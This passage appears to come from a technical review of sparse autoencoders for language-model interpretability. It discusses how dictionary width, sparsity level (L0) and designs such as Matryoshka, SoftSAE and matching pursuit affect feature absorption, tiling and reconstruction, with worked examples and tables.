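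Milder tiling does occur. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line of text along curved manifolds, which families of latents divide into sections. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* reports similar tiling in Gemma 2 and Qwen3 models when the position on a scale can be worked out from the token alone. The patterns were higher-dimensional or less coherent for tasks that combine information from several tokens or depend on meaning.

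Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five sparse autoencoder designs on Llama-3.1-8B and examined manifolds for years, days, colours and temperature. At one extreme, a compact dictionary would span a whole manifold with a small, fixed group of latents, and at the other, each latent would cover its own section and rarely fire with the others. The trained dictionaries fell between the two, with many partly redundant latents. On the manifold for years, most designs learned some latents that fired on years with the same last digit and others that encoded the decade.

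Bhalla and colleagues call this dilution. Reconstruction of a manifold kept improving as they added latents well beyond the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. This shows that real manifolds take up more latents than necessary, but not that they take up most of a dictionary. The experiment also did not measure how their share of the dictionary changes with its width, which is the subject of the allocation model.

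### Dimension and curvature

The shape of the activations also affects how quickly extra width helps. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted Gao and colleagues' law to each of the 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries. They also estimated each layer's intrinsic dimension (the number of independent ways the activation vector can vary locally) and curvature (how far the vectors depart from a flat surface).

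Zaher and colleagues held out blocks of neighbouring layers and used dimension and curvature to predict the exponent for how fast error fell with width in those layers. Together, the two quantities explained 83% of the variation in the exponent in the smaller model and 96% in the larger. The best prediction from a layer's depth alone explained 18% in the larger model and did worse than a constant in the smaller.

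Curvature was the best single predictor, but most layers had only two widths available, too few to distinguish slow improvement from a high error floor. Three layers of the smaller model had more widths. Their exponents ranged in size from 0.12 to 0.23 when the formula had no floor, but were between 0.38 and 0.40 when it included one, so these layers differed mainly in how much error the fit assigned to the floor.

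To separate the two effects, Zaher and colleagues built 150 synthetic manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. The manifolds had 4 to 16 intrinsic dimensions and independently chosen curvature, and 13 were flat. They trained TopK autoencoders with $k = 32$ and 256 to 4,096 latents on each manifold, then analysed the 113 curved manifolds with at least seven intrinsic dimensions. With fewer dimensions, the 32 active latents could span both the flat directions and the directions in which the manifold bends, so curvature would not limit reconstruction in the same way.

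| Share of variation explained by | Rate at which error falls with width | Error at 4,096 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension alone | 82% | 23% |
| Curvature alone | 9% | 51% |
| Both | 90% | 76% |

A manifold's dimension mainly determined how quickly extra latents reduced error, and its curvature mainly determined how much error remained at the largest width. The autoencoders reconstructed the flat manifolds almost perfectly. The effect of dimension fits Brill's model, in which $\beta$ is inversely proportional to dimension.

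Zaher and colleagues' experiments also support the conclusion that, at practical widths, extra latents only slowly remove the error caused by curvature. Their stronger claim, that some of this error remains however many latents there are, cannot be true of every dictionary, since an infinitely wide one could reconstruct perfectly even with $k = 1$. The widest Gemma Scope dictionaries, with a million latents, may also look worse than they should because they were trained on about a quarter of the tokens that Gao and colleagues' results suggest they needed.

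### The error that remains

Researchers use "dark matter" to mean the part of the activation vector that a dictionary fails to reconstruct. If it consisted only of rare features without a latent, a wide enough dictionary would remove it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested this on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, using a linear map to predict the error vector from the activation vector. A missing feature adds a fixed direction to the error whenever it is present, so a linear map should predict part of its contribution.

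The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the part of the error it could not predict stayed roughly constant as width grew at a fixed L0, so extra latents reduced only the predictable part. Wider dictionaries also did poorly on mostly the same tokens as narrower ones.

Engels and colleagues then trained new autoencoders on each part of the error. The one trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed its input less well, and its latents were harder to interpret, which suggests this part contains fewer undiscovered linear features. The unpredictable part still affected the language model's predictions in proportion to its size. Replacing the one-step encoder with a slower search reduced it only slightly, so poor encoding explains little of it. Curved features could account for some of the rest,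 but Engels and colleagues did not establish the cause.

### How common are real features?

Whether new latents mostly learn new features depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and nobody has measured either for the features of a language model. In their synthetic data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made feature frequency roughly inversely proportional to rank, by analogy with how often concepts occur in natural data. This corresponds to an $\alpha$ near zero.

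Michaud and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from how often latents fire in two Gemma Scope dictionaries. Firing frequency fell with rank as a power law with exponents of −0.74 and −0.57, from which they infer an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But their formula sets the exponent to $-(1+\alpha)$, so these slopes would imply an $\alpha$ between −0.43 and −0.26, well inside the regime where wider dictionaries learn new features. Neither estimate is reliable, because the frequencies of latents can differ greatly from those of features. Tiling, for example, replaces one common feature with many latents that each fire rarely.

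Michaud and colleagues also tried an approach they call highly speculative, which uses the rate at which language models themselves improve with size. If features are the units that a language model learns one by one, published rates imply an $\alpha$ of 0.07 or 0.34.

In the allocation model, the frequency of the rarest feature with a latent falls as $h^{-(1+\min(\alpha,\beta))}$. On Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found that this threshold was close to $1/h$, with $h$ counting only working latents, which implies that the smaller of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ is near zero. The threshold doesn't show which of the two is smaller. If it is $\alpha$, most new latents represent new features, but if it is $\beta$, most of them could be tiling common manifolds.

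## How many latents should fire in a real language model?

The right L0 depends on how many features are active at once in a language model, but researchers can count active features only in synthetic data. For a real model, they look for signs that L0 is wrong. The main sign so far is decoder directions that mix features, which appeared in synthetic tests when L0 was either too low or too high.

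### Signs of mixing in the decoder

In the 2025 version of *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure this mixing with the nth decoder projection score. It takes four steps:

1. Take a batch of $b$ activation vectors and subtract the offset $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ from each.
2. Compute the dot product of each result with all $h$ decoder directions, which gives $b \times h$ projections.
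3. Sort all the projections from highest to lowest.
4. Take the projection at position $n \times b$, so that an average of $n$ projections per input are higher. This is the score, $s_n^{\text{dec}}$.

Suppose an input contains only feature 0, at strength 1, and ignore the offset. In a correct dictionary of five latents, the projections are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. If L0 was too low and latents 1 to 4 each gained a component of feature 0, so that latent $i$ points along $\mathbf{f}_i + 0.3\,\mathbf{f}_0$, the projections are 1, 0.29, 0.29, 0.29 and 0.29. With $n = 2$, the score is 0 for the correct dictionary and 0.29 for the mixed one. Too high an L0 also mixes features, so the score should be lowest near the right L0. The user has to set $n$ above any plausible L0, because otherwise the score would be the strength of a feature that is present in the input.

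The 2026 version of the paper relies on a simpler measure, the average cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions, ignoring sign:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j) \rvert$$

It doesn't require activation vectors or a choice of $n$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that mixing raises it in an idealised case where all features are at right angles to each other. If each latent $i$ contains an amount $\gamma_i$ of one shared feature, the similarity between latents $i$ and $j$ is $\gamma_i\gamma_j$ instead of 0.

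If $\gamma$ were 0.3 for every latent, each pair would have a similarity of 0.09. Random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2b have an average similarity of about 0.017, so such widespread mixing would be obvious. But if only a tenth of the latents contained the shared feature, 1% of pairs would be affected, and the average would rise by less than 0.001.

The average can also rise for reasons unrelated to L0. The language model may represent related concepts with similar directions, and absorption puts the same parent direction into many child latents. Absorption becomes less common as L0 rises, so it could make the best L0 look higher than it is.

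### Estimates for Gemma and Llama

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK dictionaries of 32,768 latents at many values of L0, on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1b. They compared the projection score with results on more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which test whether a few latents can predict a labelled concept.

On Llama, the projection score had a clear minimum, as it does on synthetic data. On Gemma, it rose sharply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a long range of higher values, with its minimum somewhere in that range. The study therefore looked for the elbow, the point just before the score jumps as L0 falls. The elbow was at an L0 of about 200 in both models, where sparse probing also worked best.

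On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, BatchTopK's projection score was lowest at an L0 of 200 to 250 for every $n$ tested. JumpReLU's score had a clear minimum in the same range only with $n$ = 16,000, about half the number of latents. At high L0, JumpReLU's score rose little, and JumpReLU did much better than BatchTopK at sparse probing.

The agreement between the two measures is useful evidence because the projection score uses the decoder directions, while sparse probing uses only the encoder's activations. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso preferred $n$ near half the width because it worked best in these experiments, and an elbow on a shallow curve is hard to locate precisely. So the results are better evidence that an L0 of 10 or 20 is too low than that 200 is exactly right.

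Training a separate dictionary for every candidate L0 takes a lot of compute, so they also tried to find the right value during a single run. Their method changes L0 slightly every 100 steps, checks whether $c_{\text{dec}}$ rises or falls, and moves L0 in the better direction. It worked well on synthetic data but needed extensive tuning on real language models. The measure is noisy, reacts slowly to a change in L0, and hardly changes when L0 is just above the right value. If the search overshoots and sets L0 too low, the autoencoder may not recover even after L0 is raised again, as in the synthetic tests.

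### Why first letters favour a lower L0

The first-letter experiments of Chanin and colleagues point to a lower value. The average F1 score of the best latent for each letter was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and at about 50 to 100 in layers 13 to 25.

F1 combines precision and recall, and L0 affects them in opposite ways. At a low L0, a latent fires only when its pre-activation is high, so it is usually right when it fires but misses many words. It also misses words such as "short" because of absorption. At a high L0, it fires on more of the right words but also on faint signals caused by overlap with other features. The table shows this with invented numbers for 1,000 words, 80 of which start with S.

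| L0 | S words on which the latent fires | Other words on which it fires | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 48 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Medium | 64 | 9 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| High | 76 | 92 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

The best balance also depends on how common the feature is. If only five of the 1,000 words started with the letter, nine false firings would bring precision below 0.4. This may be one reason the results differed between letters. Chanin and colleagues warn against using the averages to choose an "optimal" L0.

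False firings affect sparse probing much less than F1, because the probe's classifier learns its own threshold. The classifier can also combine latents, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 16 in their tests on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2b. If the "starts with S" latent fails to fire on "short", a classifier with access to the "short" latent can still identify the word's first letter. Sparse probing therefore rewards the higher recall that comes with a high L0, while F1 also penalises the loss of precision.

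Other differences between the experiments may matter too. The Gemma Scope dictionaries use JumpReLU and have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and the probing tasks mostly involve the meaning of a text rather than its spelling.

Absorption scores on the same first-letter task are better at a higher L0. *SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. As $k$ rose from 20 to 160, the absorption score fell from 0.26 to 0.06 with TopK and from 0.32 to 0.06 with BatchTopK. Raising $k$ to 320 changed it little. If Gemma Scope dictionaries behave similarly, F1 peaks at a lower L0 because false firings increase, even though the latents are still becoming more complete.

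The F1 peak is therefore weak evidence that only 25 to 100 features are active at once. As on synthetic data, a lower L0 may still suit someone who wants to use single latents as detectors without training a classifier on top.

### One threshold for every latent

A single L0 may also be too low for some latents and too high for others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso plotted all the decoder projections for BatchTopK dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. At L0s of 10 and 2,000, the projections were spread widely around zero, which suggests that most latents contained parts of several features. At an L0 of 200, they were much closer to zero. At 750, most were even closer, but a large group was above 10.

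Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some latents had become cleaner at 750 while others had become more mixed. This is only one possible explanation, because the plot does not show which latents are in either group. There is also reason to doubt that 750 is right for the whole dictionary, because the compressed-sensing estimate $k \ln(h/k)$ for 750 active features is about 2,830, more than the model's 2,304 dimensions.

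After training, BatchTopK uses the same threshold for every latent, which can work badly for some features. Suppose feature A has strength 1 when present, and interference gives its latent pre-activations of up to 0.2 when it is absent. Feature B has strength 5, and its interference reaches 2. A threshold of 0.5 works for A but lets B's latent fire on interference. Raising the threshold to 2.5 fixes this, but then A's latent never fires. JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent, so it can use 0.5 for A and 2.5 for B.

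A BatchTopK latent can partly make up for this with its encoder offset, since a negative offset makes the latent harder to activate. But the offset also lowers the activation whenever the latent fires. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that encoder offsets varied much more between latents in BatchTopK than in JumpReLU, and that JumpReLU's thresholds became more varied as L0 rose. Both results fit the idea that latents need different thresholds, which may explain why JumpReLU did better at high L0. However, the two designs also differ in their losses and learning rates, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of the thresholds.

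### Varying the count by input

The number of features present probably varies between inputs as well. BatchTopK and JumpReLU allow for this, because any number of latents can pass their thresholds. Stępień and colleagues argue that this is not enough, since several high activations may be redundant rather than representing separate concepts. They prefer to predict the count directly.

An earlier design, *AdaptiveK* (2025), predicts how complex a text is from its activation vector, using a linear probe, and converts the result into a value of $k$ between a minimum and a maximum. This assumes that complex texts have more active features. SoftSAE instead learns the count while it learns to reconstruct. A small network with one hidden layer reads the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which sets the count:

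$$\hat{k} = k_{\max} \times \text{sigmoid}(\text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}))$$

In the experiments, $k_{\max}$ was twice the target average $k$. Training could not adjust $\hat{k}$ through an ordinary TopK rule, because keeping or dropping a latent is an all-or-nothing choice that provides no gradient. SoftSAE therefore multiplies each activation by a weight between 0 and 1 during most of training, and the weights add up to $\hat{k}$. If $\hat{k}$ is 2.4, for example, three latents might have weights close to 1, 1 and 0.4.

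The autoencoder can exploit this by storing information in latents with tiny weights. To prevent that, Stępień and colleagues freeze the count predictor and switch to ordinary TopK for the last 10,000 of about 146,000 training steps. They control the average count with a penalty:

$$S = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln\!\left(1 + e^{\beta(\mathbb{E}[\hat{k}] - k)}\right)$$

The penalty is close to zero while the average is well below $k$ and grows steadily once the average exceeds it. An input can use more latents than average if others use fewer. The user still has to choose $k$, so SoftSAE divides the total number of activations among inputs but does not find the right total.

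The table compares absorption scores for SoftSAE and three other designs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Lower scores are better.

| Design | $k = 20$ | $k = 80$ | $k = 160$ | $k = 320$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.255 | 0.159 | 0.060 | 0.048 |
| BatchTopK | 0.317 | 0.116 | 0.064 | 0.072 |
| Matryoshka | 0.105 | 0.015 | 0.004 | 0.110 |
| SoftSAE | 0.299 | 0.093 | 0.038 | 0.029 |

SoftSAE had less absorption than TopK and BatchTopK from $k = 80$ upwards, but it beat the Matryoshka autoencoder only at $k = 320$, where Matryoshka's score suddenly worsened. SoftSAE also had the best Targeted Probe Perturbation score at $k = 320$ (0.250, compared with 0.178 for Matryoshka), but no clear lead at lower values of $k$. It explained slightly less variance than TopK at every setting (87.4% compared with 88.2% at $k = 80$, though it used about six fewer latents per input there). SoftSAE took about six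 hours to train, compared with two and a half for the other designs.

Stępień and colleagues also tested images, where the predicted counts seem sensible. Pictures of a single object on a plain background received low counts, and crowded scenes or pictures containing text received high ones. Blurring or painting out parts of a picture lowered the count more than covering them with black rectangles, so the network may partly respond to sharp edges rather than to the number of concepts. None of these tests used data with a known number of features, so they do not show whether the predicted count is correct.

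### Training at several values of L0

Another approach is to train one dictionary to work at many values of $k$. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, call their version HierarchicalTopK. It reconstructs each input using only the strongest latent, then the strongest two, and so on up to $K$, and averages the errors:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_j \rVert^2$$

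Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j$ is the reconstruction from the $j$ strongest latents. The extra reconstructions take little compute because each one adds a single latent to the previous one. Calculating the error only at every eighth value of $j$ worked just as well.

Balagansky and colleagues trained a dictionary of 65,536 latents this way on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with $K = 128$. At $k = 32$, 64 and 128, it reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries trained separately for each value. Its automated interpretation score was almost the same at $k = 128$ as at $k = 32$, whereas the TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries scored lower when more latents could fire.

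These results don't show that the latents are disentangled. When $j$ is 1, the loss rewards a latent that represents as much of the whole vector as possible, which encourages mixing features. The interpretation score would not reveal this mixing, because it doesn't test the decoder. If the right L0 for this layer is about 200, every value from 1 to 128 is also too low.

Combining a low value of $k$ with a high one may be more promising. In the synthetic data with 20 features and a true L0 of about 5, neither $k = 4$ nor $k = 8$ alone gave the correct dictionary. Adding the two losses with equal weight gave feature 0 its own latent but left some mixing. When the $k = 8$ loss had 20 times the weight of the $k = 4$ loss, the autoencoder recovered every feature.

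A likely explanation is that the two losses correct each other. Many wrong dictionaries reconstruct well with eight active latents, but most of them do badly with four, so the low-L0 loss helps rule them out. The high-L0 loss discourages the mixing that is useful only when too few latents can fire. The test used one small data set with a known true L0, and it is unclear how to choose the two L0 values and the loss weights for a language model.

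### Choosing L0 by description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the dictionary that describes activation vectors in the fewest bits, at a fixed reconstruction error. Each active latent needs $\log_2 h$ bits to identify it and $B$ bits to record its activation, so the description of one input takes about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 h) \text{ bits}$$

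For a GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and seven bits per activation, this is 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 numbers in the original vector at the same precision would take 5,376. At the other extreme, a dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens would need only one active latent, but identifying it would take about 2,000 bits. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give a total of 13,993 bits for this case because they multiply the two terms instead of adding them, but the GPT-2 dictionary still has the shortest description.)

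They tested the idea on handwritten digits, comparing dictionaries with the same reconstruction error. Very sparse dictionaries learned latents that resembled whole digits, and dense ones learned small fragments. A dictionary between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its latents resembled pen strokes.

Minimising description length can also avoid some unnecessary splitting. In the earlier example of French and cooking, adding a latent for French cooking slightly lowers the average number of active latents. But with the most efficient code for when each latent fires, it increases the description length from 0.938 to 0.954 bits per token, so the two separate latents are better by this criterion.

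However, description length cannot find the true L0 by itself, because the user first has to choose how much error to allow, and allowing more error lowers the L0. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), which uses description length to compare designs on an image model, also has to fix the error first. If the allowed error is large, description length can favour a mixed dictionary, as reconstruction plots do, because the correct dictionary would need more active latents, and therefore more bits, to reach the same error.

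### Settings in public dictionaries

Most public dictionaries have an L0 well below 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that most dictionaries listed both on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, and in the software library SAELens had an L0 below 100. The standard dictionaries in the original Gemma Scope release have an average L0 close to 100, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

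Gemma Scope 2 (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), Google's newer collection for the Gemma 3 models, covers a wider range of L0s but also stays below 200. Every layer has target L0s of 10 and 100, in dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 latents. For four layers of each model, the targets are 10, 50 and 150, and the widest dictionaries have about a million latents. These targets are the same for models with 270 million and 27 billion parameters.

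McDougall and colleagues use JumpReLU but replace the usual penalty on L0 with one that pulls it towards a target $L_0^\star$:

$$\lambda_s\,\frac{2}{L_0^\star}\,(L_0 - L_0^\star)^2$$

This saves users from guessing which penalty strength will produce the L0 they want. It also removes a possible clue to the right L0, since JumpReLU's L0 tended to settle near the true value on synthetic data under the ordinary penalty.

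Researchers still use the sparsest of these dictionaries. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses dictionaries with an L0 between 10 and 20 to study every layer of Gemma 3 27B, and reports that its main result also holds at other values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's estimate of about 200 comes from models with one or two billion parameters. A larger model may well have more features active at once, which would put an L0 of 10 or 20 even further from the right value.

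## Which designs keep features apart on a limited budget?

Adjusting width or L0 tends to reduce one problem but worsen another. For example, a wider dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption. Since 2025, researchers have tried to get cleaner latents from the same width and L0 by changing the loss, the way the autoencoder selects latents, or how much one unit of the dictionary can represent.

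### Matryoshka autoencoders

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced a design that targets absorption, splitting and composition. They named it after Russian nesting dolls, because the dictionary contains several smaller ones. Each smaller dictionary consists of the first $m$ latents and has to reconstruct the input without help from later latents:

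$$\text{loss} = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m \rVert^2 + \lambda_p P$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. For Gemma-2-2B, the sizes in $M$ were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The encoder runs only once per input, and the usual BatchTopK rule is applied to its output, so a latent has the same activation at every level.

An example with one latent in the inner level and two in the outer level shows why this discourages absorption. As in the earlier absorption example, the parent feature appears alone on 20% of inputs and with its child on 5%. Both features have strength 1, and their directions are at right angles.

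| Dictionary | Inner error | Outer error | Total error | Average number active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disentangled | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.30 |
| Absorbing | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.25 |
| Parent latent tilted 7° towards the child | 0.041 | 0.003 | 0.044 | 0.30 |

An ordinary autoencoder has only the outer error, which is zero for both the disentangled and the absorbing dictionary, so training favors the absorbing one because it uses fewer active latents. The Matryoshka loss adds the inner error. In the absorbing dictionary, the parent latent is inactive when the child feature is present, so the inner level misses both features on those inputs, making the inner error twice that of the disentangled dictionary. The absorbing dictionary is then no better than one without a child latent, which has the same total error and number of active latents.

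On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka dictionary had far less first-letter absorption than BatchTopK (a score of 0.05 versus 0.49). It needed an average of one latent per first letter, while BatchTopK needed three. It also had the best scores for Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) and Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), and it outperformed BatchTopK on sparse probing at every L0. Most scores improved or held steady as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents.

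For a small model trained on children's stories, for example, an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, the matching latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents had both a general latent for these words and specific latents for individual names.

At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka dictionary explained slightly less variance than BatchTopK (70% compared with 72%), and training it with five levels took about 50% longer. Using three levels improved loss recovered but gave worse absorption and SCR scores. Ten levels reduced absorption slightly but made loss recovered and automated interpretation much worse.

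Matryoshka's advantage may not extend to every model. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained several designs on GPT-2 small with the same data and number of latents. Matryoshka had more first-letter absorption than TopK on average at all three widths and all three values of L0. With 24,576 latents and an L0 of 120, absorption was 37.5% for Matryoshka and 21.7% for TopK.

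One possible reason is that these L0s are high for such a small model. An L0 of 120 is 16% of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, while an L0 of 40 is less than 2% of Gemma-2-2B's 2,304. Bussmann and colleagues give a similar explanation for why Matryoshka did slightly worse than other designs at high L0 on a chess-playing model with 512 dimensions. In the SoftSAE experiments on Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka's absorption score also worsened suddenly at $k = 320$, or 14% of the dimensions. But Matryoshka still did worse than TopK on GPT-2 small at an L0 of 60, so this can't be the whole explanation. Both teams found that their own design had the least absorption in their main comparison, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

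### Why the inner levels hedge, and how to rebalance them

The third row of the table shows a side effect. Tilting the parent latent towards the child lowers the inner error by more than it raises the outer error. If the second latent fires only when the child is present, the total error for a tilt of $\theta$ is

$$0.40 \sin^2\theta + 0.05\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

The loss is lowest when the parent latent tilts about 7 degrees toward the child, so that it contains 0.12 parts of the child to one part of the parent. In an ordinary autoencoder with two latents, this tilt would only increase the error.

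The inner level hedges because it has to reconstruct two features with one latent. Chanin and colleagues point out that every inner level is in effect a narrow autoencoder, and they found the most hedging in ordinary dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer. The smallest level in the Gemma experiment, with 2,048 latents, is within this range. This level should also contain the most general concepts, so hedging affects the latents that the design is meant to protect.

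Their remedy is to give each level's error a weight $\beta_m$:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{m \in M} \beta_m \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m \rVert^2 + \lambda_p P$$

Equal weights give the standard Matryoshka loss. Setting every weight except the outermost to zero gives an ordinary autoencoder. In the two-level example with an inner weight of $\beta$ and an outer weight of 1, the best tilt satisfies

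$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{\beta}{2(1+\beta)}$$

Reducing $\beta$ from 1 to 0.25 cuts the child's share in the parent latent from 0.12 to 0.05. But it also cuts the extra error that absorption causes from 0.05 to 0.0125, so a weaker sparsity pressure is enough to cause absorption again.

Chanin and colleagues tested this balance on a parent feature with three equally common children. The parent latent's encoder gained positive components of the children when $\beta$ was high, a sign of hedging, and negative components when $\beta$ was zero, a sign of absorption. At 0.25, the two effects nearly cancelled and the dictionary was almost correct. When the children appeared on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, no single $\beta$ worked for all three. At the best value, 0.17, the parent latent still hedged the most common child slightly and lost some activation to the rarest.

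Chanin and colleagues then trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b with five levels, the smallest of which had 128 latents. Each level's weight was a fixed multiple of the weight of the next larger level, and they trained ten dictionaries for each multiple. A multiple of about 0.75, which gives the innermost level a weight of 0.32, produced better sparse probing, TPP and splitting scores than the standard Matryoshka loss or an ordinary autoencoder, and absorption remained low. SCR scores were better at higher multiples, which they could not explain. Sparse probing is the more useful evidence here, since Chanin later advised against relying on SCR or TPP.

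It is easy to give the inner levels too little weight. Bussmann and colleagues tried making each level's weight proportional to the number of latents it adds, which gave the innermost of their five levels about a seventeenth of the outermost level's weight. Reconstruction improved, but the absorption and SCR scores got worse. Rebalancing requires no extra training time for a single dictionary, but finding good weights may require training several.

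### Choosing latents one after another

Matching-pursuit autoencoders target a different failure, the errors that an encoder makes because it computes all its activations at once. They have no separate encoder. Instead, they use the decoder directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, each of length one, to select latents one at a time:

1. Start with a residual equal to the input, $\mathbf{r}_0 = \mathbf{x}$.
2. Compute the dot product of the residual with every decoder direction, and select the latent with the largest.
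3. Add this dot product to the latent's activation.
4. Subtract the latent's contribution from the residual: $\mathbf{r}_{t+1} = \mathbf{r}_t - (\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{r}_t)\,\mathbf{d}_i$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been $k$ selections.

Suppose a dictionary has latents for "dog", "wolf" and "past tense". The dog and wolf directions have a dot product of 0.8, and the past-tense direction is at right angles to both. The input contains "dog" at strength 1 and "past tense" at strength 0.3.

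| Step | Dog | Wolf | Past tense | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | Dog, at 1.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | Past tense, at 0.3 |

A TopK autoencoder with $k = 2$ whose encoder copies these directions would select only from the first row, keeping "dog" and "wolf". Matching pursuit subtracts the dog direction first, which leaves nothing to reconstruct along the wolf direction. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents this as a way to select more varied latents.

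*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) connects the method to hierarchical features. Earlier research suggests that language models represent parent and child concepts at right angles, while concepts on the same level, such as two kinds of animal, can overlap. After each selection, the subtraction leaves a residual at right angles to the latent just selected, so the next latent should tend to come from another level. The subtraction guarantees a right angle only with the latest latent, whereas orthogonal matching pursuit, described earlier, guarantees this for every latent selected so far. In the paper's experiments, however, the method's residuals were often nearly at right angles to all the selected latents.

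Matching pursuit does not prevent absorption, however. If a child latent's direction includes the parent feature, then on an input with both features at strength 1, its dot product with the input is 1.41, compared with 1 for the parent latent. Matching pursuit therefore selects the child latent first, which leaves nothing for the parent latent to reconstruct. An ordinary encoder has to learn a negative component to keep the parent latent inactive here, while matching pursuit does it automatically.

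Users can change the number of active latents after training. Each selection reduces the squared error by $(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{r}_t)^2$, so more steps never make the reconstruction worse, whereas a TopK autoencoder often reconstructs worse when $k$ differs from its training value. However, each step compares the residual with the whole dictionary, which makes encoding slower. In a direct implementation, 40 selections take about 40 times as much arithmetic as a standard encoder.

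In vision-language models, *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports features shared by images and text that standard encoders missed. In language models, however, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso find that matching-pursuit autoencoders reconstruct activation vectors well but score poorly on SAEBench, while Matryoshka autoencoders do the reverse. They suspect that a more powerful encoder can use accidental overlap between features to reduce reconstruction error without learning the features themselves.

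### Groups of latents for features with several dimensions

A feature such as the month of the year can take up several dimensions, and ordinary dictionaries tend to spread such a feature over many latents. Dalili and Mahdavi calculated how many latents this can require. Suppose a feature of strength 1 can vary freely in $q$ dimensions, and at most $j$ latents can be active for it, where $j$ is less than $q$. To keep the reconstruction within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the feature, the number of latents must be at least

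$$N \geq C \left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(q-j)/j}$$

where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. For a three-dimensional feature with one active latent, halving the allowed distance multiplies this minimum by four. With two active latents, it rises by a factor of only 1.4. Three active latents can reconstruct the feature exactly with a dictionary of just three directions if activations can be negative, or six if they cannot.

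Their alternative, the subspace-aware autoencoder, treats a group of $r$ latents as one unit. The encoder computes $r$ numbers for each group, $\mathbf{p}_g = E_g \mathbf{x}$, and keeps the $s$ groups for which this list has the greatest length. All $r$ latents in a selected group can contribute, with either sign, so L0 is $s \times r$. The loss is

$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_g \lVert D_g E_g \rVert_*$$

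where $E_g$ and $D_g$ are the group's encoder and decoder matrices. The second term is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which encourages each group to use only as many dimensions as it needs.

Dalili and Mahdavi compared this design with TopK on synthetic data with 256 features in 768 dimensions. Four features were active on each input, and all dictionaries had 4,096 decoder directions. For TopK, the table shows how many latents accounted for 90% of its contribution to one feature. For the subspace-aware design, it shows how many groups covered 90% of the feature's dimensions. Each group had 16 latents at an L0 of 64 and eight at an L0 of 32.

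| Dimensions of the feature | TopK latents, L0 = 64 | TopK latents, L0 = 32 | Groups, L0 = 64 | Groups, L0 = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
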